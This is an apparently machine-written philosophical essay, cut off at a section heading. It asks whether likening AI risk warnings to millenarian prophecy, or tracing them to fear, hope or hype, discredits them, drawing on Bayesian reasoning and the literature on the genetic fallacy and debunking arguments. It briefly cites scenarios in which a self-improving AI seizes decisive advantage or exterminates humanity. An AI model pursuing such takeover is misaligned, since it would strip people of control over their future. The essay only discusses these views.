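# Whether apocalyptic resemblance or psychological origin discredits a risk argument

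## What is being claimed when a warning about AI is called a new apocalypse?

Some philosophers, AI researchers and company heads believe that what happens with AI in the coming years or decades will largely settle humanity's long-run future. Many critics reply that prophets have announced the end of the world for two thousand years, and the world is still here. Other critics attribute the belief to fear, hope or money. Both replies address what the claim resembles or why people hold it, but not the reasons its defenders give. Whether such replies can discredit a warning is a question about logic and probability as much as about AI.

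The comparison with religion goes back at least to 2016, when Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligent machines "Religion 2.0" in a talk that Boing Boing summarised in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* It has since become common. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) likened belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can match people across most mental tasks) to a conspiracy theory and to waiting for the Second Coming. Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at Georgia Tech, subtitled his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", and told MIT Technology Review that companies and governments have a business incentive to push the myth. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council,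 Ruby Thelot (2026) compared the story of AI doom with older prophecies stage by stage and judged it "no different than the ones of yesteryears".

### The decisive-era claim

The idea that this is the decisive era is older than the current AI boom. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He was thinking of the powers that people in general were gaining from science. He thought that if humanity survived them, its descendants could spread through the galaxy, and after that no single disaster could wipe them all out. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit asserted the hinge claim in print without arguing for it. MacAskill thinks the claim is unlikely, but he describes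 two worldviews that could support it.

The time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the period in which humanity has the means to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom, or the settlements on other planets, that would make it safe. MacAskill attaches two conditions that public warnings often leave out: the risk of extinction must be higher now than later, and people must be able to reduce it. A hypothetical example shows why the first condition matters. If the risk is 10 per cent every century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add just one. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent this century and practically nothing afterwards, with a billion years to follow. Removing it now would then add a hundred million years on average. This century is equally dangerous in both cases, but it is decisive only in the latter.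 The condition that people can reduce the risk matters because a high risk that nobody could reduce would give nobody a reason to act.

MacAskill's examples of such perils are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. AI joins them if AI itself might kill everyone.

The other worldview is value lock-in, the view that someone will invent a technology that lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version. In MacAskill's summary, a machine gains the power to improve its own intelligence, does so repeatedly, and perhaps within days or weeks is more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. Bostrom thought that the first such machine might well gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. He wrote that "its goals would then determine how humanity's cosmic endowment will be used", meaning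 all the resources within reach in the universe. If people manage to control the machine, their preferences determine this instead, and the result lasts just as long.

Values could lock in without anyone dying, and Bostrom counted extremely good outcomes among the possibilities, along with outcomes as bad as extinction. The claim that this era is decisive therefore does not depend on doom or on a date as near as 2030. A critic who refutes "AI will kill us all within five years" has refuted a much stronger claim. Heaven and Mueller dispute a more basic premise, that machines of general human ability are coming at all. If they are right, most of the case that AI makes this era decisive fails. Even if they are wrong, a defender still has to show that the effects of such machines will last.

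MacAskill also distinguishes "influential" times from "pivotal" ones. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending resources then, given what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all later history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an especially influential one. The decisive-era claim is about pivotal times, so evidence that nobody yet knows what to do about AI counts against spending money on it now, but not against the claim.

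### Millenarianism

The word "millenarianism" comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars of religion use it more broadly. The historian Frederic Baumgartner, whom Thelot cites, described millennialism as belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society that will change all things. Jean-François Mayer, writing in a handbook on new religious movements, distinguishes millenarianism, in which the new age comes through cataclysm, from millennialism, in which it comes more peacefully, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A serviceable definition of millenarianism is belief in a coming total transformation of the world, often through catastrophe.

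Thelot breaks the typical millenarian story into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when survival is at stake, a rescue by some higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, the trials are mass unemployment, the rescuer is the technologist who solves the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human ones), and utopia is digital life amid abundance. The fit is less exact than it looks, because Thelot takes the stages from different people. The promise of escape from the body comes from enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil, while warnings of extinction come mostly from people who fear what the enthusiasts are building.

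Ben Landau-Taylor raises a related reservation in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), a history of predictions that technology would end civilisation. He points out that medieval and later millenarians expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia, whereas modern prophets of technological ruin expect machines to bring about destruction. By that standard, a warning of extinction alone is hardly millenarian, but a warning of value lock-in comes a good deal closer because it predicts a permanent new order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the AI pessimists, has held a view that includes both outcomes. As Landau-Taylor reports it, a superintelligent machine exterminates humanity by default, but creates a permanent utopia if its makers get its goals exactly right on the first try.

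### Resemblance and origin

An argument from resemblance treats a claim as doubtful because it looks like earlier claims that proved false. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, prints his warning above one about fossil fuels that it attributes to Greta Thunberg, and above Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. The editorial board wrote that it would be concerned if it had not already heard "countless predictions" of this kind. Its inference rests entirely on the resemblance to those predictions and requires no knowledge of AI.

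An argument from origin casts doubt on a claim by pointing to what caused people to believe it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, answered the same warning in October 2026 by asking where it came from. In his account, the AI industry has set the terms of debate for years, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and building up a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists showed little interest in the origin of such claims when they heard them from Coxon and then from his colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. The real counter-argument, Ball writes, is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

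Critics often combine the argument from resemblance with the argument from psychological origin. In a single sentence, Thelot infers from the likeness between AI warnings and old prophecies that the warnings express "repressed ancient anxieties", and concludes that they should therefore matter less to policy. Each step needs its own support. The resemblance matters only if there is a record of similar claims and how they turned out. The appeal to anxiety requires an account of how the belief arose and why beliefs that arise that way tend to be wrong.

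One can also notice the likeness without inferring anything from it about the danger. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) covers a debate in which Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up to heaven. Singler said she was concerned with how people describe the risks of AI, not with whether AI is dangerous. Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, did not think the religious language was a reason to take the risks lightly. Heaven wrote that he did not mean his parallel to dismiss AI researchers' results.

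### Four things that "discredited" can mean

A person who calls a warning discredited may mean that it is false, unjustified, less probable than it seemed, or not worth hearing. A warning can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

To call the decisive-era claim *false* is to say that AI will not settle the future. Heaven comes close to saying this when he calls the smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". To call the claim *unjustified* is to say that the people who believe it lack good reasons. Someone who reads in a horoscope that the train will be late has no good reason to expect a delay, even if the train does turn out to be late. Justification also varies between believers, since another passenger may have read the departure board. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the second kind of criticism in *AI going rogue?*. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed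 papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. If they are right, those papers are a poor basis for believing in the risk, but the size of the risk remains an open question.

If discrediting a claim means making it less probable, then evidence that should lower someone's confidence from 20 per cent to 15 discredits it, though few critics who use the word mean so small a drop. Landau-Taylor's conclusion is similarly modest. After a century of failed predictions of technological apocalypse, he asks readers not to believe the next one until they see an argument for it with no missing steps.

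*Not worth hearing* is a practical judgement about attention that depends on the stakes and the effort of listening as well as on probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a gas leak justifies a telephone call, while a near-certain claim about the colour of next year's buses may not be worth reading. Thelot's remark about policy is a judgement of this kind, as is the recommendation of Bareis and colleagues to shift attention from the worst imaginable consequences of AI to how societies are embedding it now.

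Much bad reasoning on the subject comes from switching between these meanings. A critic shows that many people picked up their fear of AI from films, which would make their belief unjustified, and concludes that there is nothing to fear. Defenders make a similar mistake when they argue that the claim must be fairly probable because nobody has shown it to be false.

### Credence, base rates and evidence

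Working out how much less probable a claim has become takes a little arithmetic. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Medical testing is the usual example of how credences should change.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. That share is the base rate, and the group in which someone counted it, here the whole population, is the reference class. A doctor picks a woman at random and tests her. Before the result arrives, the doctor's credence that she is ill should be 0.001. This is the prior, the credence held before a given piece of evidence comes in; with nothing else to go on, the base rate is the sensible place to get it from. The test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of people who have the disease and for 5 per cent of people who do not. A positive result is therefore 18 times likelier if she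 is ill than if she is healthy, and 18 is the Bayes factor. The rule for combining the two uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Her odds of being ill were 1 to 999. After a positive result they are 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 5,085 positive results come from people with the disease, so she is very probably well, even though the test was good and her result was positive.

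If the woman had instead come to the clinic because she had symptoms, and one in ten people with those symptoms has the disease, her odds would start at 1 to 9. The same positive result would raise them to 18 to 9, making her probability of being ill two in three. The test is equally good in both cases, so the rise from 2 per cent to 67 comes from the choice of reference class. Disputes about AI and prophecy often depend on the same choice, because a warning from an AI researcher belongs both to the class of all announcements that the end is near and to the much smaller class of warnings by engineers about the thing they are building.

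Evidence lowers credence when its Bayes factor is below 1 and leaves it unchanged when the factor is exactly 1. A negative test result comes up for 10 per cent of the ill and 95 per cent of the healthy, which gives a factor of roughly 0.1. For the woman with symptoms, it would cut the chance of illness from 10 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. Resemblance to an apocalypse therefore lowers credence in a warning only if the warning is more likely to look apocalyptic when it is false than when it is true, and pointing out the resemblance does not establish this.

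Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases and setting its details aside, as the doctor did with the woman picked at random. Taking the inside view means starting from how this particular body or technology works and what it is likely to do next. Landau-Taylor uses the outside view for most of his essay, but he grants that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should weigh separately from the trend.

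## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

A belief's origin sometimes bears on whether the belief is true. Someone who learns that a news story came from a satirical website, for example, should stop believing it. People who warn about AI are often told that they believe what they do only because they are afraid. A common reply is that this commits the genetic fallacy, the error of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true when the origin is irrelevant to that. The reply works only if the origin is in fact irrelevant. Philosophers have spent decades working out how cases where the origin matters differ from fallacious ones, mostly with examples from religion, morality and everyday life.

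### How the fallacy got its name

Maarten Boudry (2021), in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, credits the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, American philosophers who published a logic textbook in 1934. Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates it to the 1920s or 1930s. The term first described the mistake of confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. For example, knowing that geometry began with surveyors measuring fields doesn't tell you which axioms a theorem depends on. Later textbooks applied the term to beliefs in general, and they still disagree about details, such as whether the fallacy includes praising a belief for its origin or only attacking it.

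In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach supplied the terms that most later discussions use. The context of discovery is how a physicist comes upon a theorem, which psychology and history study. The context of justification is the argument the physicist later gives to show that the facts support it. Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating something from the first context as if it belonged to the second. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Andrew Ward (2010) reports Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach cared so much about the distinction because of the Nazis. He had lost his post in Berlin when they came to power, and their ideologues distinguished "Jewish" science from "Aryan" science. If facts about who proposed a theory belong only to the context of discovery, they cannot make the theory any better or worse.

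In 1941, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the popular version of this mistake, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to hold his belief. Lewis named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again. Lewis thought Bulverism had become the normal way to argue in the twentieth century.

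His remedy was to check whether a belief is true before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man says he has a large balance at the bank and you suspect him of wishful thinking. You can't find out how much money he has by studying his character, so you have to do the sums. His wishes matter only if the sums come out wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake. This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But if the man has lost his records and is speaking from memory, his tendency to wishful thinking is among the best evidence you have.

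Lewis was writing against a powerful tradition of explaining beliefs by their origins. Nietzsche had claimed of belief in God that "with the insight into that origin the belief falls away", and Marx and Freud had their own accounts of where respectable opinions came from. Amia Srinivasan (2015) suggests in *The Archimedean Urge* that one could tell much of the century's intellectual history as a conflict between people who traced ideas to their origins and people, such as Karl Popper, who thought that doing so was irrelevant to the ideas' truth and morally harmful.

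### What the fallacy forbids

German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and according to Boudry, Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. When Western governments considered bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized the Nazi precedent. This argument against the bans fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on anything the Nazis believed. Other researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

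The same holds when the origin is private. Some medical historians have suggested that Karl Marx's theory of alienation grew out of a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Guy Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that this would cast no doubt on the theory even if true, because a critic would still have to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave. Klement's example is a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents will not re-elect her otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as it would not be made right if it had cost her campaign money, though people might then admire her courage.

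In all these cases, someone judges a claim true or false by how a person came to believe it, even though there are reasons that bear on the claim directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, describes the error as confusing the original cause of a belief with everything that now counts for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé is supposed to have first seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that it would not matter if he had got the idea from a fraudulent medium.

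Yudkowsky also warns that people who have accepted an idea tend to find support for it wherever they look, so the later support may owe more to the original source than they realise. Someone who discovers that a source was untrustworthy should therefore re-examine everything that came from it, and should be suspicious if all of it turns out to have been right anyway. They should not simply adopt the opposite beliefs, because an untrustworthy source is not reliably wrong.

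Kahane distinguishes two ways Marx's illness might have influenced his view. It might have driven him to look for good reasons for the view, which then sustained it. In that case the illness explains why he started looking and does not count against his belief. Or it might also have determined which reasons struck him as good, in which case they are rationalisations. Finding a motive for a belief shows only that one of these explanations might apply. To establish the second, an accuser needs further evidence about how the person treated the arguments.

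### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

A new fact can count against a belief by rebutting it, which means giving evidence that it is false, or by undercutting it, which means giving evidence that the person's grounds for the belief do not support it. The philosopher John Pollock, who made the distinction standard, illustrated undercutting with an object that looks red. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on the object, you can no longer tell its colour by looking, but you have no reason to think it is some other colour, because red things also look red under a red lamp.

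Suppose the woman whose positive test result raised her chance of being ill from one in ten to two in three now learns that the laboratory lost her sample and tossed a coin to decide what to report. The coin was as likely to come up positive if she was healthy as if she was ill, so the Bayes factor of her result is 1 instead of 18, and her chance of being ill goes back to one in ten. The news about the coin is undercutting evidence. A negative result from a properly conducted test would have been rebutting evidence, and would have lowered her chance of being ill to about 1 per cent.

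Undercutting evidence can therefore greatly lower a credence without being evidence that the belief is false. It returns the believer to the credence the rest of the evidence supports, which for this woman is 10 per cent. If a patient's other symptoms had already made the illness nearly certain, losing the test result would hardly change the credence.

Often the discovery is less clear-cut. If the woman learns only that the laboratory tossed coins for half its patients, her chance of being ill is about 22 per cent. That is closer to 10 than to 67 because her positive result makes it more likely that the laboratory tossed a coin for her. Half of all coin tosses come up positive, but only 13.5 per cent of proper tests do for people with her symptoms.

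### Reasoning from origins to truth

The origin of a belief can also count in its favor, and Klement thinks that such arguments succeed more often than arguments that use a belief's origin against it. If someone with good eyesight, standing a few feet away in daylight, believes that the cat is on the mat, the cat is probably on the mat. This argument rests entirely on how the belief came about, and nobody would call it a fallacy. Its general form is that the belief came from a reliable process, one that produces many more true beliefs than false ones, so the belief is probably true.

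To argue that a belief is false because of its origin, one must show that the process that produced it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. Wishful thinking doesn't qualify, nor does a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Klement's few candidates include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions.

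Unlike the teenagers, the astrologer need not have any tendency towards error. A detailed prediction is already unlikely to come true, and the position of the planets does not make it likelier. Someone who learns that a prophecy came from astrology may be right to call it probably false, but only because its prior probability was low. A critic who wants to say the same about a warning has to defend a low prior separately, because the warning's origin does not establish one.

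People rarely know exactly how a belief arose, so they usually have to infer it. Klement imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows he does not get such beliefs from magic eight balls, so the best explanation for his conviction is that he read it in a newspaper or got it from a similarly reliable source. The belief is therefore probably true. Klement calls this reasoning self-referential abduction ("abduction" is the usual term for inference to the best explanation).

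Klement applies the same reasoning to weightier disputes. Many people have traditionally believed that the Christian scriptures describe a man who really lived, and one might argue that the best explanation of their belief is that he did. A critic may answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains it better. Klement shows that this reply is legitimate, even though it looks like the genetic fallacy, because the first speaker had already used the origin of the belief as evidence. If the critic is right, that argument fails, and whether the man existed remains an open question. The same goes for any appeal to how many people hold a view or how clever they are. If someone argues that AI researchers would not be so worried if there were nothing to worry about, other explanations of their worry become relevant.

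Boudry thinks the notion of a genetic fallacy does more harm than good. He argues that a belief's origin is irrelevant only if there is solid independent evidence for the belief, such as a mathematical proof, and that many disputed beliefs lack such evidence. His best example is the Ouija board. Several people rest their hands on a glass, which spells out words by moving from letter to letter, although none of them feels they are steering it. Psychologists have found that people move the glass through tiny muscle movements they don't notice. This discovery does not strictly rule out ghosts, but it removes the only reason anyone at the table had for believing in them. Since ghosts were improbable to begin with, the belief is now hardly credible.

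Boudry applies the same treatment to religion. On one theory in the cognitive science of religion, people evolved to be quick to suspect that an unseen agent is nearby, because missing a real enemy is more dangerous than imagining a false one, and belief in gods is a by-product. If so, feeling that somebody is there is poor evidence that somebody is. But Boudry also says that cognitive science can explain why belief in God seems so compelling "despite its falsity", and nothing in the theory shows that the belief is false. Like Bulver, he assumes that a belief is false and explains why people hold it. His argument needs only the weaker premise that believers lack good independent evidence. Many theologians would dispute that premise, and he would have to examine their arguments to establish it.

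### Kahane's schema

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Kahane reduces such arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

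The clearest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin flip explains the belief but has no connection with whether it is true, so the belief is unjustified. The person may have been blameless while unaware of how the belief arose, but Kahane argues that on any plausible view of justification, they cannot justifiably keep it once they know.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because it requires an off-track process that leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. An irrelevant influence is not enough, since every belief has one in its history. Kahane supposes that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics and so might never have come to believe in relativity. That does not undermine his belief, because his lack of musical talent only led him to physics, where he then reasoned about relativity.

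Freud's account of religion is a good test of the schema. In *The Future of an Illusion* he examined the belief that all good will eventually be rewarded and all evil punished, in a later life if not in this one. As Ward summarises him, the belief comes from a need to make human helplessness tolerable, and people build it from memories of their helplessness as children. In Kahane's terms, the causal premise is that this need explains why people believe in a just afterlife. The epistemic premise is that the need would produce the same belief whether or not there was an afterlife. The conclusion is that people who believe in it for this reason are not justified.

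The epistemic premise is fairly strong as long as nothing connects the need to the fact, but some believers will say that something does. Calvin taught that God gave people a faculty for sensing the divine, and a Calvinist could say that the longing for protection is part of it. Freud cannot rule that out by describing the longing in more detail. He would have to argue that there is no such faculty, and he could hardly do that without discussing whether God exists.

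The causal premise is harder to defend. Freud had evidence that religious belief is comforting, but that does not show that comfort explains the belief. Most believers also had religious parents, and some have read arguments for the existence of God and found them convincing. For those convinced by arguments, Freud would need to show that the wish for comfort determined which arguments convinced them. At best, then, Freud's argument applies to only some believers, and a critic has to find out which.

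Even if both premises hold, the argument shows only that people are not entitled to believe in an afterlife. There could still be one. Freud used "illusion" for a belief that springs from a wish, and he noted that such a belief can come true, as when a girl from a modest family dreams of marrying a prince and then does. Kahane adds that showing a belief to be unjustified does not justify its opposite. There may be an equally good debunking explanation for why some people deny an afterlife, perhaps that they cannot bear the thought of being judged.

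Kahane also explains why a belief's origin matters more in some disputes than in others. When people can give reasons for a belief, those reasons are worth assessing, whatever led to the belief. But people eventually run out of reasons, especially in ethics, and appeal to an intuition that something just is wrong or worthwhile. If a debunker can explain away that intuition, the belief may have no other support to examine.

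### When is a process off track?

Kahane leaves the idea of tracking the truth to intuition. Daniel Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, surveys attempts to make it precise, drawing on disputes about morality, mathematics, colour, religion and much else. He starts with the example of a book about events on a distant planet. You believe what it says until you learn that its author was writing fiction and had no information about any such planet. Everyone agrees that you should then stop believing it, but philosophers disagree about why.

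The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes whoever takes it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that her belief came only from such a pill should stop relying on it until she has looked the battle up, even though Napoleon did lose. A good test of when a belief's origin counts against it should give that result without discrediting ordinary beliefs.

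One proposal is that a belief must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it if it had been false. The pill belief fails this test, as it should, because the pill would have worked just as well if Napoleon had won. But many reasonable beliefs fail too. Someone who posts a letter to a friend across town believes that it will arrive, and would believe this even if it were going to be lost. Some bad beliefs also pass the test. Suppose a pill makes a man believe that there is no largest prime number. This is a necessary truth, so it could not have been false, and Korman explains that the belief automatically counts as sensitive on the standard analysis. But if the man has never seen a proof and learns about the pill, he should have doubts about it.

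Another proposal is that a belief must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. This handles the letter case better, since letters rarely go astray, but not the prime number case. The theorem could not have been false, and if the man was always going to take the pill, he could not easily have believed anything else, so his belief counts as safe.

Some debunkers argue instead that the belief could be true only by a huge coincidence. Korman replies with the example of a teacher whose class list shows that all thirty students enrolled for next term are called Sam. The teacher should believe it, despite the odds, because the list is good evidence. A coincidence gives grounds for doubt when the only evidence for it comes from the process under suspicion.

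The most direct proposal is that people should give up a belief if they think the fact it concerns plays no part in explaining why they hold it. Napoleon's defeat had nothing to do with why the woman believes in it, so she should give the belief up. But this rule would also require people to give up every belief about the future. Tomorrow's sunrise, for example, cannot help cause anyone to believe in it today. Korman describes a repair that allows a belief to stand if some further fact explains both the belief and the event. The laws of nature explain why the sun will rise, and they also help explain why people expect it to. He warns that the repair may also protect the beliefs that debunkers want to discredit. The fact that feeding children helps them survive may explain both why people evolved to believe that feeding them is good and why it is good.

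The repaired rule matters for any argument about a forecast, because future events cannot cause anything now. A critic therefore cannot dismiss a warning about AI on the grounds that the future disaster did not cause it. The critic has to show that the warning and the disaster would have no common cause, such as properties of the machines that researchers have already observed.

Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, instead asks what the believer has learned. She starts with a worry of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford,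 and that is no reason to think it sound.

In Vavova's clearest case, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. You think the data overwhelmingly show that they do, so you buy your grandmother a dog. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of those participants came to believe what the cues suggested. The experimenters cannot tell you which group you were in.

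Vavova argues that you should now be less confident, and that you cannot restore your confidence by reasoning that, since pets do help and you believe they do, you must have been in the lucky group. The experimenter can dismiss the thought that she was primed too. It is possible, as it is possible that she is a brain in a vat, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have been given a fifty per cent chance of having been primed.

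Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. She calls this the Good Independent Reason Principle. "Mistaken" here covers being biased or unreliable as well as being wrong. "Independent" means that the reason must not rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it, so you can't use them to conclude that you were lucky.

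This principle gives the right answer in all the earlier cases. Both people who took the pills have good reason to think their beliefs came from an unreliable process, and the person who posted a letter has no such reason. The principle's weakness is that it gives no formula for how much to revise a belief, and Vavova concedes there is more to say about which reasons count as independent. When the probabilities are known, as they were at the careless laboratory, we can use them to help calculate how much to revise.

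Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful that a belief's origin can count against it by itself. He points out that explaining why someone believes something often means giving their grounds for it. His memory that Tom's new baby is named Owen both causes his belief that the baby is a boy and gives him a good reason for it. As Vavova reports his view, when an origin does seem worrying, the worry comes from something else, usually disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong. Even if Harvard had no graduate students, White argues, Cohen's remaining worry would still be about disagreement, because clever people trained there would have rejected the distinction.

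Vavova replies by imagining a dictator who brainwashes everyone into agreement. A citizen who discovers the brainwashing still has good reason to doubt her beliefs, which seems enough to show that disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. White's suggestion still fits many everyday accusations. For example, "You only think that because you live in California" is worrying mainly if equally well-informed people elsewhere disagree.

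Seyed Mohammad Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is unsettling but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that this discovery can still give the believer a practical reason to do something about it.

### Arguments that prove too much

Vavova notes that irrelevant factors influence every belief. For example, part of the reason people believe the continents move is that they went to school after the 1960s. If an irrelevant influence were enough to discredit a belief, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including that irrelevant influences discredit beliefs. The argument would therefore give no more reason to doubt the belief under attack than any other, and it would leave the critic with no justified alternative.

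Lewis made this point against the Freudians and Marxists of his day. If their accounts of hidden motives discredit all thinking, they discredit Freud's and Marx's as well. If they discredit only some of it, the way to find out which is to examine the arguments themselves.

In modern moral philosophy, the evolutionary version of the argument is that people believe what they do about right and wrong because they evolved to, so they are not justified in believing it. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* states this argument and then attacks it. Peter Singer uses evolution more selectively. He argues that the common reluctance to push one person to their death to save five others is a relic of our evolutionary past, and that moral philosophers should therefore give such intuitions less weight. This would favour utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the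 most good overall.

Kahane asks why the debunking should stop there. Evolution also explains why people care about others at all, and utilitarianism depends on that concern. Someone who discounts it too might fall back on self-interest, but evolution explains self-interest at least as easily. Sharon Street has argued that this kind of debunking undermines every belief about objective value. Without insisting that she is right, Kahane argues that anyone who uses evolution against an opponent's values has to show why the same explanation doesn't undermine their own.

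Three qualifications limit this reply. First, a process can be reliable on one subject but not another, so a debunker who appeals to evolution need not doubt everything. Animals that misjudged the distance to a cliff left fewer descendants, which helps explain why evolution produced good eyesight, but it is much less obvious why it would have produced accurate beliefs about objective value. Second, showing that a principle undermines itself does not always show that it is false. Korman explains that if a rule about explanation rules out belief in the rule itself, certain critics cannot consistently use it, but it may still be correct. Third, a debunking argument need not be all or nothing. Kahane suggests that if an off-track process accounts for part of someone's confidence, they should lower that confidence in proportion.

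### Four questions to ask

Anyone can test an argument from origin with four questions, whether it is aimed at a warning or at the people who dismiss the warning.

1. Is the causal story true? It needs evidence that the alleged cause explains why these particular people hold the belief, beyond the fact that it could. A motive that merely drew someone to a subject does no harm.
2. Is the process unreliable on this subject? Wishful thinking is a poor guide to bank balances. Other processes, such as trusting specialists, may work well in one field and badly in another.
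3. Does the belief have other support? If there are reasons that do not depend on the suspect process, they need an answer of their own, and sufficiently strong ones screen off the origin altogether. If there are none, credence should go back to what it would have been without the process, which may be high or low.
4. Does the same story undermine the critic? If fear could explain why one side believes in a danger, a wish for reassurance could explain why the other side does not, and the critic needs evidence that one of these is at work and the other is not.

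## Do fear, hope or self-interest explain belief that AI is decisive?

People who doubt the decisive-era claim have proposed many causes for belief in it: fear of death, a wish for meaning, the vividness of one's own time, confirmation bias, science fiction, the influence of like-minded friends, and commercial hype. Each is a claim about why particular people hold this belief, so evidence can support or count against it. Some have little more than a plausible story behind them, while surveys have examined others, and those surveys also cover people who expect much less from AI.

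### Fear, meaning and science fiction

Thelot's "repressed ancient anxieties" belong to a long tradition of tracing prophecies to the fear of death. The best-known psychological version is terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die cling harder to the worldview that gives their lives meaning. In one classic experiment, Americans who had just written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect.

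Even if the theory is right, it is unclear whether it predicts belief or disbelief. A person who dreads death might accept a warning of extinction because it puts the dread into words, or reject it because the thought is unbearable. Since the theory fits either reaction, it does not explain why someone had one rather than the other.

Most people seem to see AI as a threat to their wish for meaning. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked American adults to choose between two statements. 64 per cent agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 per cent that it will free people to find greater purpose. A wish for meaning might still influence the few who work on AI or its dangers, since they can see their work as saving the world, but a poll of the general public can't show whether it does.

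Fear also poorly explains the beliefs of the people closest to the technology. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between an apprehensive public and AI insiders, who were profoundly optimistic. If emotion was distorting the insiders' judgement at the time, it was more likely hope than fear.

Hopes and fears about AI are mostly practical. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, and 48 per cent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear was job loss, which 64 per cent shared, followed by people becoming dependent on AI to think for them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) adds that respondents, given 20 possible harms, worried far more often about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI running out of control.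 If films were the main source of the public's fears, rogue machines would probably rank much higher. Novels may well have drawn some AI researchers to the subject, but that alone would not discredit the conclusions they later reached.

### Li Si and the one moment in ten thousand ages

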